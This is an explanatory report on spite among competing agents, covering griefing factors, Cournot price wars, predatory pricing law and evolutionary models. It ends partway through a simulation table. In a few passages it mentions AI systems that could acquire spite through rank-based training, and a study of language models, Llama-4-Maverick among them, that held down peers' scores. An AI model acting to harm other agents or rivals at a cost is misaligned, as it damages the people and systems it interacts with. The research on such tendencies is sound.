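# Spite among competing agents: harming rivals at one's own cost, and the risk of monopoly and market failure

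## What counts as spite, and how it enters an agent's objective

Spite is a preference for a rival to get a lower payoff, held for its own sake and not as a means to later profit. Economists study it in auctions and in competition between firms, biologists study it in animals, and psychologists study it in laboratory games. Some AI safety researchers now ask whether trained systems could acquire it. The standard theory of markets assumes that each agent cares only about what it gets itself. Well-known results depend on that assumption, including the result that bidders in certain auctions do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. If some participants also want the others to do badly, part of this theory fails. How much of it fails depends on how much those participants would give up to harm others, and on how much harm that sacrifice does.

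A minimal case has two agents, A and B. Only A has a choice, B cannot respond, and the two never meet again.

| A's choice | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave B alone | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Harm B | 9 | 5 | 14 | 4 |

Suppose an agent can give up one point to make B lose five. It will not do so if it counts only its own points or wants the largest total, but it will if it wants to finish ahead of B. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review laboratory games of this type with human players, including one by Abbink and Herrmann with the same ratio of one to five. About a quarter of the participants destroyed their partner's money when random losses could hide what they had done. But both players could destroy money in that game, and more than half of those who did so expected their partner to do the same, so fear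 may explain part of the result.

### Weighted spite and the rate of sacrifice

Most formal work puts the rival's payoff directly into the agent's objective. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, let each bidder maximise a weighted difference between its own profit and that of its competitors:

(1 − α) × own payoff − α × sum of rivals' payoffs

The spite weight α runs from 0, where the agent is selfish in the ordinary sense, to 1, where it is completely malicious and would give up everything it owns to make someone else lose a cent.

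The weight α is hard to interpret directly. Dividing the objective by 1 − α gives the agent's own payoff minus g times the sum of its rivals' payoffs, where g = α/(1 − α), and does not change which option ranks highest. This g is the rate of sacrifice, the most of its own payoff that the agent will give up to reduce its rivals' total payoff by one unit. An agent with α = 1/3 has g = 0.5, so it will sacrifice up to half a point for each point its rivals lose.

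*On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) uses this second form. Each trader's objective is its own utility plus a weighted sum of the other traders' utilities. The weights range from −1 to 1, and a negative weight means spite. A weight of −1 corresponds to α = 1/2, so no trader gives up more than one unit of utility to take one unit from another. Because each pair of traders has its own weight, a seller can be spiteful towards other sellers and indifferent to buyers, or the reverse.

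### The griefing factor

Whether an agent acts on spite depends on its rate of sacrifice and on how much harm the situation lets it do for each unit it loses. Cryptocurrency research measures the second with the griefing factor. "Griefing" was originally slang in multiplayer games for harming others at some loss to oneself. According to *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic security models, Vitalik Buterin introduced the factor in draft work on Casper, a protocol for the Ethereum blockchain, and defined it as the victim's penalty divided by the attacker's. *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies* (Cheung, Leonardos and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version, in which one agent deviates from a starting set of choices and the factor is the total loss of all the others divided by the deviator's own loss. In the table the factor is 5. According to *PREStO* (2019), a framework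 for comparing blockchain protocols, a factor of 1 means that the agent must lose a dollar for every dollar the others lose.

The two numbers combine into one rule. Suppose an action costs the agent c and costs its rivals L in total. The first term of the weighted objective falls by (1 − α)c, and the smaller payoff of the rivals adds αL. The agent gains on balance when αL is larger than (1 − α)c. Dividing both sides by (1 − α)c gives

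g × (L/c) > 1

A spiteful agent therefore takes a harmful action when its rate of sacrifice times the griefing factor exceeds 1. For A, this means 5g > 1, so g must be above 0.2 and α above 1/6.

| Spite weight α | Rate of sacrifice g | Harms when the griefing factor exceeds | Would it harm B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no factor is high enough | No |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 9 | No |
| 1/6 | 0.2 | 5 | Indifferent |
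| 1/3 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 | Yes |

An agent can thus value its own points almost five times as highly as B's losses and still harm B. If A lost 4 points instead of 1 by doing the same harm, the griefing factor would drop to 1.25, and only agents with α above 4/9 would go ahead. If A loses nothing, the griefing factor is not finite, and any positive g is enough. If the action is profitable in itself, a selfish agent also takes it, so the rule is not needed.

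When an agent has many rivals, its choice can depend on whether it considers their total loss or each rival's loss separately. Suppose A gives up 1 point to take half a point from each of ten rivals. The rivals lose 5 points in total, so the factor is again 5, and a weighted agent with g above 0.2 would do it. But A loses half a point relative to each rival, so an agent that cares about its lead over the average rival would refuse. For such cases, Cheung and colleagues define an individual griefing factor, one victim's loss divided by the harmer's own, which is only 0.5 here.

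The linear form also assumes that only the amount of damage matters. Jeon and Mago propose a utility function with separate terms for the damage inflicted, the act of destroying itself, relative payoffs, and returning unkindness. A person who enjoys the act for its own sake would give up as much to destroy one point as to destroy five, and no single value of g describes that person.

### Spite only when it is free

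A stricter kind of agent never gives up any of its own payoff to harm a rival. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) studies bidders with lexicographic preferences, which means that one aim has absolute priority over the other. The bidder first maximises its own payoff. Among options that leave this payoff equal, it picks one that hurts a rival, provided nobody else gains. In the table, such an agent would not harm B, because doing so would lower its own payoff by a point.

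They argue for this version on the grounds that shareholders are usually unwilling to bear a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor, whereas weighted spite implies that a firm will accept a loss if its competitors suffer a much greater one. That is plausible for a listed telecoms company, though they offer it as a reason for the modelling choice, not as a measurement. It doesn't apply to a person who bids with their own money or to a software agent whose training rewarded rank.

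Data on free harm do not show which form of spite is correct. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, repeatedly let people harm anonymous others at no cost and without the victim noticing. Most either did no harm or did the maximum. Under both forms, a spiteful person does the maximum, because each additional unit of harm is welcome when it is free.

The two forms lead to different behavior at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two selfish firms are at such an equilibrium, and moving a distance x from its best choice costs the first firm x² and its rival 2x. A move of 1 costs the firm 1 and the rival 2, a griefing factor of 2. A move of 0.1 costs the firm only 0.01 and the rival 0.2, a factor of 20. Small deviations from an agent's best choice cost it very little but can do much more damage to others. If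 the first firm had g = 0.1, it would move by exactly 0.1, and any positive weight would make it move somewhat, but a lexicographic firm would not move. This slightly weakens the shareholder argument, since owners who would veto a visible loss may never notice a loss of 0.01.

The same issue affects the vocabulary of market design. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns bids into an allocation and payments. It is incentive compatible if reporting one's true value is an equilibrium, and individually rational if an honest participant never ends up worse off than by staying out. Both properties normally concern only an agent's own payoff. An auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid has both, but a losing bidder can still make the winner pay more, at no cost to itself, by raising its bid to just below the winner's. Aradhye and colleagues prove that for a single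 item, only threshold mechanisms, which make fixed-price offers to agents one after another in a fixed order, keep both properties and prevent this.

### Envy, punishment, strategic harm and competition

Envy is a dislike of having less than someone else. In the table, where both agents start at 10, an envious agent has no reason to harm B, but it would harm B if B started at 20. A spiteful agent harms B in either case. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which capuchin monkeys cut off a partner's food when the partner had more, regardless of how the partner got it. Watson and colleagues interpret this as spite, but envy explains it at least as well, since the partner had more. *neuralFOMO* (2025), which tested eight language models, calls similar conduct "envy-like". Meta's Llama-4-Maverick,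 for example, held down its peers' points and became more aggressive when it was behind.

Punishment uses harm to change what the target does next, so the motive to punish should disappear when the target cannot learn from the harm and nobody else is watching. Watson and colleagues contrast the capuchins with chimpanzees, which were most likely to remove a partner's food after the partner had stolen. However, Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue from laboratory and field evidence that people who accept a loss to harm others often want to equalise or raise their own standing, and that their targets frequently retaliate instead of reforming.

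Strategic harm is done for profit. *Griefing-Penalty* (2020) analyses an attacker on the Lightning Network, a system for fast Bitcoin payments whose operators earn fees for passing payments along. The attacker exhausts a competitor's channels so that payments have to pass through its own, and collects the fees. Without a penalty for such attacks, the attacker cannot lose money. Once the penalty exceeds the fees, a profit-seeking attacker stops, but a spiteful one might pay the penalty and continue.

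In ordinary competition, a rival's loss is a by-product. A bakery that sells better bread takes customers from the shop across the road, but it would bake the same bread even if that shop's owner lost nothing. In *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička distinguish competitive from adversarial actions by their outcomes. A competitive action raises the agent's own payoff without lowering the agents' combined payoff. An adversarial action substantially lowers the combined payoff and brings the agent a loss or only a small gain. A's harm to B, which reduces the total from 20 to 14, is adversarial by this definition. The definition is useful to an observer who can see payoffs but not motives, though it groups spite with some strategic harm.

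### Reading a motive from an act

A single act is usually compatible with several of these motives. In August 2020 Cellcom, an Israeli telecoms group, paid 30% more than its competitor Pelephone for a worse bundle of 5G frequencies. Its chief executive wrote that evening, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Even if he was right about the bidding, the other groups might have benefited from making Cellcom poorer, since they would still be competing with it for customers.

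Spite is also hard to distinguish from other motives in laboratory games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts, or rejects and leaves both with nothing. A person who rejects a low offer may be enforcing fairness or may want to keep the proposer from getting ahead. In *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* (Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2015), 713 residents of Granada played both roles. Impatient participants demanded more as responders, which fits either motive, but they also offered less as proposers, which fits spite better than fairness. Their partners' expected earnings fell while their own did not fall measurably, so poor judgement is not an obvious explanation either. The effects were small, around 3 to 6% of the sum at stake.

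Some of the confusion about spite arises because different fields define it differently. For biologists, a spiteful act is one that leaves both the actor and the target with a net cost. Natural selection can favour it when the victim is less closely related to the actor than average and the actor's relatives benefit, but known cases are extremely rare. Harm without a cost to the actor is not spite in this sense, and Watson and colleagues criticise experiments that count it. Auction theorists include spite in an agent's objective without specifying where it comes from. Brandt and colleagues mention two possible sources, inherent spitefulness and closed markets where a competitor's loss is likely to bring future gains, though the second is strategic harm. In the AI literature, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically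 motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. This definition includes revenge for its own sake and hostility to one group, but excludes punishment meant only to deter. They add that nobody yet has good tests to tell a spiteful AI system from one that punishes for sound reasons.

### Damage to a rival and damage to a market

Harming a rival does not always harm the market. A bidder who drives up the winner's price in an auction moves money from the winner to the seller, but the item still goes to the same buyer. Monopolisation, in which one agent comes to control a market because rivals leave or cannot enter, is more serious. Cheung and colleagues see a tendency towards it in cryptocurrency mining, where a miner can give up some profit to gain market share. Market failure is an outcome in which trades that would benefit both sides do not happen, or resources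 are wasted. In some of Lombardi and Tonin's examples, each side holds goods that the other wants, and spite on one side is enough to make no trade the only equilibrium.

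## Competing firms: lower prices at first, then the exit of the weaker one

Spite between competing sellers helps their customers at first. The easiest way for a firm to lower a rival's profit is to sell more, because this pushes down the price that both receive. Customers suffer later, if one firm closes and the other has the market to itself. The example below shows both stages. Its numbers were calculated for this report using the standard model of quantity competition, Cournot competition, and do not describe a real market.

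Two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision, and the price is then 1 minus the total quantity, so 0.6 units sell at 0.4 each. Production is free for now. Each firm maximises its own profit minus g times its rival's profit, where g is the rate of sacrifice. With quantities q₁ and q₂, firm 1's objective is

q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂) − g × q₂(1 − q₁ − q₂)

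When firm 1 adds a little output, it earns the price on the extra units but lowers the price of the units it already sells. A selfish firm stops where these two effects balance. A spiteful firm also counts the lower price on its rival's q₂ units as a gain, so it goes further. Its best quantity is

q₁ = (1 − (1 − g)q₂) / 2

and firm 2 follows the same rule. Both therefore produce 1/(3 − g), and the price is (1 − g)/(3 − g).

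| Rate of sacrifice g | Quantity per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

At g = 1, q₂ drops out of firm 1's rule, so firm 1 produces 0.5, the amount it would produce alone in the market, whatever its rival does. When both firms produce this amount, total output is 1 and the price falls to cost. Lexicographic spite changes nothing here, because a selfish firm has only one best quantity.

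With more firms, it takes less spite to push the price down to cost, because each extra unit a firm sells lowers the price for all its rivals at once. If each of n equal firms maximizes its own profit minus g times the sum of its rivals' profits, the price reaches cost at g = 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three firms and 0.1 for eleven. A firm that cares only about its lead over the average rival has this same g.

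### Reaching the same price by imitation

Firms can arrive at this price without disliking each other. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) studies firms that tend to copy whatever has been successful and occasionally experiment. In the long run, they all produce the quantity at which price equals marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), which economists call the Walrasian outcome.

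The free-production example shows why. Both firms start at 0.33 and earn 0.111. One then raises its quantity to 0.40, and the price drops to 0.27. It now earns 0.107, less than before, but its rival earns only 0.089. A firm that imitates the highest earner will copy the larger quantity, after which both earn 0.08. Copying continues until each firm produces 0.50 and neither earns anything. It stops there because a firm that cut back to 0.40 would earn less than its rival, 0.04 against 0.05. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends the result to other games, including contests for a prize and the use of shared resources. The result depends on short memories, however, since imitators that compare average profits over a long history can end up at the collusive quantity instead.

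Convergence on the competitive quantity also depends on firms having identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) point out in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that a firm with slightly lower fixed costs can move away from that quantity and still earn the most. The others then copy its output without realising that it earns more because of its lower costs. If firms can vary output in small enough steps, the market will spend some time in every state in which all firms produce the same quantity.

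They tested this with 45 students in London, who played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds. The students did not know how their payoffs depended on their choices, but after each round they saw what the other two had done and earned. In some groups one player received a fixed bonus of 50 points per round, about 6% of the profit at the selfish equilibrium. Such a bonus raised profits by more than 35% in simulations of noisy imitation, but it had no significant effect on the students. With or without the bonus, they chose the competitive quantity most often, and their average profits were about 40% below those of the selfish equilibrium.

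This doesn't show that the students were spiteful, because people who don't know the payoff rule have little to go on except what worked for others. It is harder to explain in this way two earlier experiments that Apesteguia and colleagues cite, where information about rivals made competition more intense even among players who knew enough to work out the selfish equilibrium. Those players may have been copying anyway, or they may have wanted to earn more than their rivals.

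### A weaker rival

Now suppose that each unit costs firm 2 0.2 to make, while firm 1 still produces for free.

| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Quantities | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| g = 1 | g = 1 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| g = 1 | Selfish, unaware of the spite | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
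| g = 1 | Selfish, aware of the spite | 0.50 and 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.0225 |
| Selfish, aware of the spite | g = 1 | 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Either | Has left | 0.50 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

If both firms are selfish, firm 2 survives with a third of the sales. If both have g = 1, the price falls to half of firm 2's unit cost, and firm 2 loses 0.04 each period. If the firms have equal g, these losses begin once g exceeds 0.75.

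A selfish firm would stop producing at that price. Firm 2, being spiteful, prefers to stay, because leaving would save it 0.04 but let firm 1 earn 0.25 instead of 0.05. Staying therefore has a griefing factor of 5, and at g = 1 any factor above 1 is enough to keep firm 2 in the market. It closes only when its cash runs out or its lenders refuse to cover further losses. The price then rises from 0.10 to 0.50, which is higher than before the fight.

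### When it pays to be known as spiteful

Suppose instead that only firm 1 is spiteful and firm 2 doesn't know this. Firm 2 still produces 0.20, and firm 1 gives up 0.01 of profit to reduce firm 2's profit by 0.02. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, uses such behaviour to dispute the idea that only firms that maximise profit survive. A firm that harms its competitors more than itself reduces their chance of survival more than its own. This requires market power, since a firm too small to affect the price cannot hurt its rivals by producing more.

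If firm 2 does know, it cuts its output to 0.15, because producing 0.20 would push the price too low. With firm 2 producing less, firm 1 earns 0.175, more than the 0.16 it earned when it was selfish, so its spite is now profitable.

A selfish firm 1 could not get the same result by announcing that it will produce 0.50. If firm 2 believed the announcement and cut its output to 0.15, firm 1 would earn most by producing 0.425, so firm 2 has no reason to believe it. Firm 2 can believe a spiteful firm 1, because 0.50 is that firm's best choice. Owners who care only about money could therefore gain by hiring a manager who is known to hate the competition. Firm 1 earns the most here, 0.18, when g = 3. But spite only pays off against a rival that cuts its output in response. Against a firm 2 with g = 1, firm 1 earns 0.09 if it is selfish and 0.05 if it also has g = 1.

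Merely suspecting a rival of spite can have a similar effect to knowing of it. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) examines firms that choose the quantity that is safest if the rival does its worst. If neither firm in the free-production market can produce more than 0.50, the paper implies that each produces only 0.25. The price rises to 0.50, the monopoly level, and each firm earns 0.125, more than at the selfish equilibrium. Buyers therefore lose when firms only fear spite, although they gain when firms are actually spiteful.

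Firm 2's retreat leaves it vulnerable. Suppose it also pays a fixed cost of 0.03 per period, such as rent, which it can avoid only by closing. Against a selfish firm 1, it has 0.01 left after this cost. Against a firm 1 that it knows has g = 1, it loses 0.0075 and leaves the market. A rate of sacrifice of about 0.46 would be enough to drive it out. Buyers see the price fall from 0.40 to 0.35 while firm 2 remains, then rise to 0.50 after it leaves.

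The exit harms buyers, but it may not harm the economy as a whole. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they pay, falls from 0.18 in the selfish market to 0.125 under monopoly. But the exit also saves firm 2's production and fixed costs, and the sum of buyers' surplus and profits rises from 0.35 to 0.375. If firm 2 had been as efficient as firm 1, its exit would have reduced this sum from 0.41 to 0.375, but it would then have stayed, because it would have earned 0.0625 before fixed costs against the spiteful firm.

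### Predatory pricing

A patient selfish firm may fight in exactly the same way. In predatory pricing, a firm accepts low profits or losses until a rival leaves, then raises its price and recovers what it gave up. Lawyers call this recovery recoupment. Suppose firm 1 cares only about profit and produces 0.50 before firm 2 can adjust. Firm 1 gives up 0.01 of profit per period, and firm 2 can no longer cover its fixed cost. After firm 2 exits, firm 1 earns 0.09 more per period than it did at the start. Ignoring interest, one period of monopoly makes up for the profit lost in nine periods of fighting.

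A larger increase in output is much less attractive to firm 1. If it produces 0.70, the price drops to 0.10, and firm 1 loses 0.09 per period while firm 2, still producing 0.20, loses only 0.06. *Competition And Monopoly*, a U.S. Department of Justice report that the department withdrew in 2009, recounts that the economist John McGee made this objection in 1958. A firm that uses low prices to take its rival's customers has to serve them itself, so it sells more at a loss than the rival does. If firm 1 raises its output by x above 0.40, it loses x² and firm 2 loses 0.2x. The griefing factor is therefore 0.2/x, which is above 1 for increases smaller than 0.2 and below 1 for larger ones. McGee's objection is thus strong for a price war against a healthy competitor and weak when the competitor is barely breaking even.

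The predator can also cut prices only where the rival sells. *Turkish Competition Board Fines Dominant Chlor-Alkali Producer For Predatory Pricing* (2026), by the law firm Kolcuoğlu Demirkan Koçaklı, describes a case against the chemicals producer Koruma Klor. Two firms had entered its market in late 2023. The Board found that Koruma Klor then sold below cost in particular regions, to particular customers and in public tenders, and fined it about 164 million lira. The company argued that its product portfolio as a whole was profitable. Selective cuts can leave a predator profitable overall because it loses money on only a few sales, while the entrant may lose most of its business.

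If other firms would enter as soon as the price rose, a firm could not recover its losses from a price war, so only a spiteful firm would have a reason to start one.

### What competition law looks for

In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), a cigarette maker complained that a rival had cut its prices to force up the price of generic cigarettes. The US Supreme Court held that such a plaintiff must prove that the rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs and that the rival had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. The plaintiff failed to prove the second point. *The Evolving Role of Business Torts in Antitrust Litigation* quotes a remark from the same judgment that even "an act of pure malice" against a competitor does not by itself violate antitrust law.

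European law is stricter on this point, though only for dominant firms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) treat a price below average variable cost as predatory, because the firm loses money on each sale and can have no economic aim except to eliminate competitors. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is predatory if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. Neither rule requires that the firm be able to recover its losses. A dominant firm that sells below cost out of spite, in a market where it could never raise prices afterwards, would therefore break European law but probably not American law.

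There is a case for the American position, since buyers in such a market benefit from the low prices without paying higher ones later. The American test can also catch a spiteful firm that can raise its price after the rival leaves, because the test concerns the prospect of recoupment, not the motive. However, courts may underestimate that prospect. Hemphill and Weiser's *Beyond Brooke Group* criticises the Supreme Court's suggestion that predation is implausible and argues that judges should assess each claim on the evidence.

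Neither European nor American law would stop firm 1 in the example. It has no production costs, and even with a fixed cost of 0.03, its average total cost at a quantity of 0.50 is 0.06, well below the price of 0.35 at which it drives out firm 2. Under European law, a price above average total cost cannot be predatory, and American law also allows such prices. The only firm that sells below cost is firm 2, the smaller one, when both firms are spiteful.

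This gap is deliberate, because courts cannot easily tell a hostile price cut from an ordinary one, and a rule against hostility would make firms afraid to lower prices. The Department of Justice report gives the example of Continental Baking, which sold frozen apple pies in Utah at $2.85 a dozen. Utah Pie, the local competitor, responded by charging $2.75. The Supreme Court later found that Continental had engaged in predatory pricing. Robert Bork, a judge and antitrust scholar, complained that the defendants had been convicted of competing.

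Bork thought the law should watch for firms using cheaper ways to harm rivals that don't require expanding their own output. Economists call the main group of these methods "raising rivals' costs". Suppose firm 1 can raise firm 2's unit cost from 0.2 to 0.3. If both are selfish, firm 2's profit falls from 0.04 to 0.018, too little to cover its fixed cost of 0.03. Firm 1's profit rises from 0.16 to 0.188, so it would pay up to 0.028 per period to do this. If firm 1 were known to have g = 1, it would pay up to 0.0375. In the selfish case, the price rises to 0.43 before either firm leaves, so buyers don't get even a temporary benefit.

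A firm can harm competitors by buying more of an input than it needs, or by overpaying for it, so that they cannot get it cheaply. In Antitrust Chronicle's *Predatory Pricing* (2022), Alderman and Blair discuss such an accusation by the Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Company against Weyerhaeuser. The European guidelines list more direct methods, including paying customers to delay selling a competitor's products and dismantling infrastructure that a competitor needs. The European Commission treats conduct as harmful by its nature if it brings a dominant firm no economic benefit other than restricting competition. That description fits spite better than any price test does, because it does not depend on the firm's costs or prices.

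### Whether new entrants undo the monopoly

A common objection to fears of monopoly is that high prices attract new firms. The Supreme Court has argued that without barriers to entry, a predator presumably cannot keep prices high for long. In the example, a newcomer with the same costs as firm 2 would earn 0.01 after fixed costs against a selfish firm 1, so it would enter and the price would return to 0.40.

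But a newcomer has to consider the price after it enters, and it can infer little about that from the present price of 0.50. If it knows that firm 1 has g = 1, it expects to lose 0.0075 and stays away. If it is unsure, and will discover firm 1's motive only after paying the fixed cost, it stays away when it thinks the probability of spite is above 4/7. The Department of Justice report describes the same effect for firms with a history of predation, whose reputation becomes a barrier to entry. A selfish firm may have to fight several costly price wars to acquire that reputation.

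A more efficient newcomer can still enter. If firm 1 produces 0.50, a selfish entrant with the same fixed cost makes a profit if its unit cost is below about 0.15. At g = 1, spite therefore protects firm 1 from much less efficient competitors, but not from those with costs close to its own. Other barriers can keep out even efficient competitors. In the Turkish case, the Board pointed to large investments, permits and the incumbent's know-how.

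## Why agents come to value a rival's loss

The examples so far assumed that some firms were spiteful without explaining why. In a large population whose members meet at random and cannot see each other's motives, agents that give up profit to hurt others should lose out to agents that keep it. But spite can spread if the population is small, if rivals can tell who is spiteful, or if agents choose whom they deal with. Training might also produce spite in AI systems, for instance by rewarding them for beating other agents.

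### Survival by rank in a small population

Suppose n agents compete, and the less successful copy the more successful or go out of business. An agent then survives by earning more than the others, even if it earns little. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the biologist John Maynard Smith's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy from infinite to finite populations. A strategy that all agents share is evolutionarily stable in a finite population if no single agent that deviates from it can end up better off than those that keep to it.

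A deviator ends up better off if its own payoff exceeds the average payoff of the other n − 1 agents. A stable strategy is therefore one that, when everyone else uses it too, maximises

own payoff − (sum of the others' payoffs) / (n − 1)

This is the weighted objective with g = 1/(n − 1), or α = 1/n. The weight g falls from 1 with two agents to about 0.001 with a thousand. In quantity competition among identical firms, the price falls to cost at this same g, which is why imitation leads to the same price.

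For harm to spread in this way, its griefing factor must be above n − 1, where n is the number of agents. Suppose every agent has 10 points and one gives up 1 point to make another lose 5, a griefing factor of 5. The harmer has 9 left. If there are five agents, the other four now average 8.75, so the harmer is ahead of their average. If there are eleven, the other ten average 9.5, so the harmer is behind. Only the harmer gives up a point, but every bystander also moves ahead of the victim, and a larger population has more bystanders.

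If all five agents copy the harmer and pick their victims at random, each ends up with 4 points on average instead of 10. None of them can improve its rank by stopping alone, because it would average 5 points while the others averaged 5.25.

Schaffer's argument is about behaviour, and an agent could behave this way without wanting anyone to lose. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008) examines whether the preference itself would spread. Pairs of agents from a population of N compete for a prize by spending money, and each agent's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Agents act on their preferences, but only the money they earn determines which preferences spread. The stable rate of sacrifice is again 1/(N − 1).

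Two selfish players in this contest each spend a quarter of the prize and earn a quarter of it on average. If one of them has g = 1 and the other knows this, the spiteful player spends 4/9 of the prize and the selfish one spends 2/9. The spiteful player then earns 2/9 on average, which is twice as much as its opponent earns but less than the quarter it would earn if it were selfish. Its spite lowers its own earnings by 1/36 of the prize and its opponent's by 5/36, a griefing factor of 5. It therefore earns more than the average of the other members of the population only if the population has fewer than six members.

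The relevant population is the set of agents whose success is compared, which can be much smaller than the whole species or industry. Male fig wasps, for example, compete for females inside a single fig. Konrad and Morath (2015) apply finite-population stability to small groups such as neighbouring countries, and find that players reject a wider range of peaceful divisions in favour of violent conflict.

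However, Leininger points out that such contests use up resources and so tend to shrink the population, which should favour groups that suppress spite. He leaves this for future research.

### Negative relatedness

The biologist W. D. Hamilton derived the same number from genetics. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a trait if −C + RB is positive, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the effect on the recipient and R is their relatedness. Harm has a negative B, so a costly harmful trait can spread only if R is negative.

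Relatedness can be negative because it measures similarity relative to an average. If that average covers the whole population, it includes the actor, which is identical to itself, so everyone else is slightly less similar to the actor than average. In a well-mixed population of N, their relatedness to the actor is −1/(N − 1). A behavior that harms another individual by L and the actor by c therefore spreads when L/(N − 1) is greater than c, which is Schaffer's condition.

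*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) argues that harming others indiscriminately in a small population is selfish rather than spiteful. The harm reduces the competition that the actor's own offspring face, and if this benefit is counted as the actor's own, the actor gains overall. In the paper's model, spite in the biological sense requires an actor to direct harm at individuals less similar to it than those who benefit from the reduced competition.

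A model of animals that hold territories larger than they need was originally interpreted as showing spite. A reanalysis gives the same territory size but classifies the behaviour as selfish, so the disagreement is about how to classify the behaviour, not about what the animals will do. The reanalysis also leaves the question of motive open. If selection for rank produced an animal that disliked its neighbours' success in itself, a biologist would call that animal selfish and an economist would call it spiteful.

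### Spite that others can see

A spiteful firm can earn more than a selfish one if its rival knows it is spiteful, because the rival then cuts its output. The spiteful firm still harms its rival because it wants to, not as a strategy to raise profit. The extra profit explains why firms with this preference survive.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) show in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way an agent's preferences could differ from its actual payoffs, some amount of difference benefits the agent by changing how opponents play. Evolution that rewards actual payoffs will therefore not eliminate preferences that differ from those payoffs.

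Agents come to value a rival's loss because a slight departure from selfishness costs a firm little profit, while the rival's reaction can raise its profit by much more. In the market with free production, two selfish firms each earn 0.111. If one firm instead has g = 0.1, it loses about 0.0003 when the other does not know, but gains about 0.0034 when the other knows and cuts its output.

This result applies to generosity as well as spite, since generosity is the profitable departure in some games. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarises several models of this. Bester and Güth found that altruism is stable when each agent's actions benefit the other, and Bolle and Possajennikov extended their model to explain spite when actions harm the other. *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov, 1999) finds that spite is stable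 for a large set of parameters in a model with a quadratic payoff function.

Whether a reputation for spite pays depends largely on whether the rival gives way. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the more likely one is to keep going, the more the other gains by swerving. Economists call this strategic substitution. Quantity competition is another example. If the rival responds to aggression with more aggression, a reputation for spite makes both worse off. Leininger's contest lies between these cases. Close to the selfish equilibrium, a small increase in one player's spending barely changes the other's best response, so visible spite gains nothing there. This is why the stable g is zero when the population is infinite.

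Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) identify conditions under which players who also care about relative payoffs earn strictly more than the selfish players in the same game. Spite can still make the population as a whole poorer. Suppose pairs of firms from a large population meet in the free-production market and each can see the other's g. At the stable value of g, which is 1/3, each firm earns 0.094. It would earn 0.111 if all firms were selfish, but only 0.09 if it alone became selfish.

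The main objection is that preferences are hard to see, and a spiteful agent whose spite goes unrecognised gives up some of its own payoff without winning concessions. *Evolution of Preferences*, by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, models a large population whose members meet at random and make the best choices given their preferences. In this model, neither kindness nor hostility towards others gives an agent an advantage if opponents cannot observe its preferences. Possajennikov likewise finds that only selfish preferences are stable under incomplete information.

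Heifetz and colleagues reply that selfishness need not prevail even when preferences are imperfectly observed. The two positions are compatible. If there is no chance of detection, spite only hurts the spiteful agent. But slight spite hurts that agent so little that even a modest chance of detection can make it worthwhile. Imitation is a harder problem, because a selfish agent that could pass for spiteful would get the same concessions without having to carry out threats harmful to itself.

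### Choosing whom to meet

Spite can also spread in a large population if spiteful agents meet harmless ones more often than they would by chance. Suppose an agent can lower its partner's payoff by b by lowering its own by c. With probability r it meets an agent that behaves differently from itself, and otherwise it meets someone at random. Harming spreads when r is greater than c/b. Since b/c is the griefing factor, this is the same rule as before, with r in place of g.

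Computer simulations show that agents can learn to meet each other in this pattern. In one such model there are 50 agents, each either social or spiteful. In every round, each agent chooses another to visit, and the two interact. Payoffs are scaled so that b + c = 1:

| | Partner is social | Partner is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Social agent gets | 1 | c |
| Spiteful agent gets | b | 0 |

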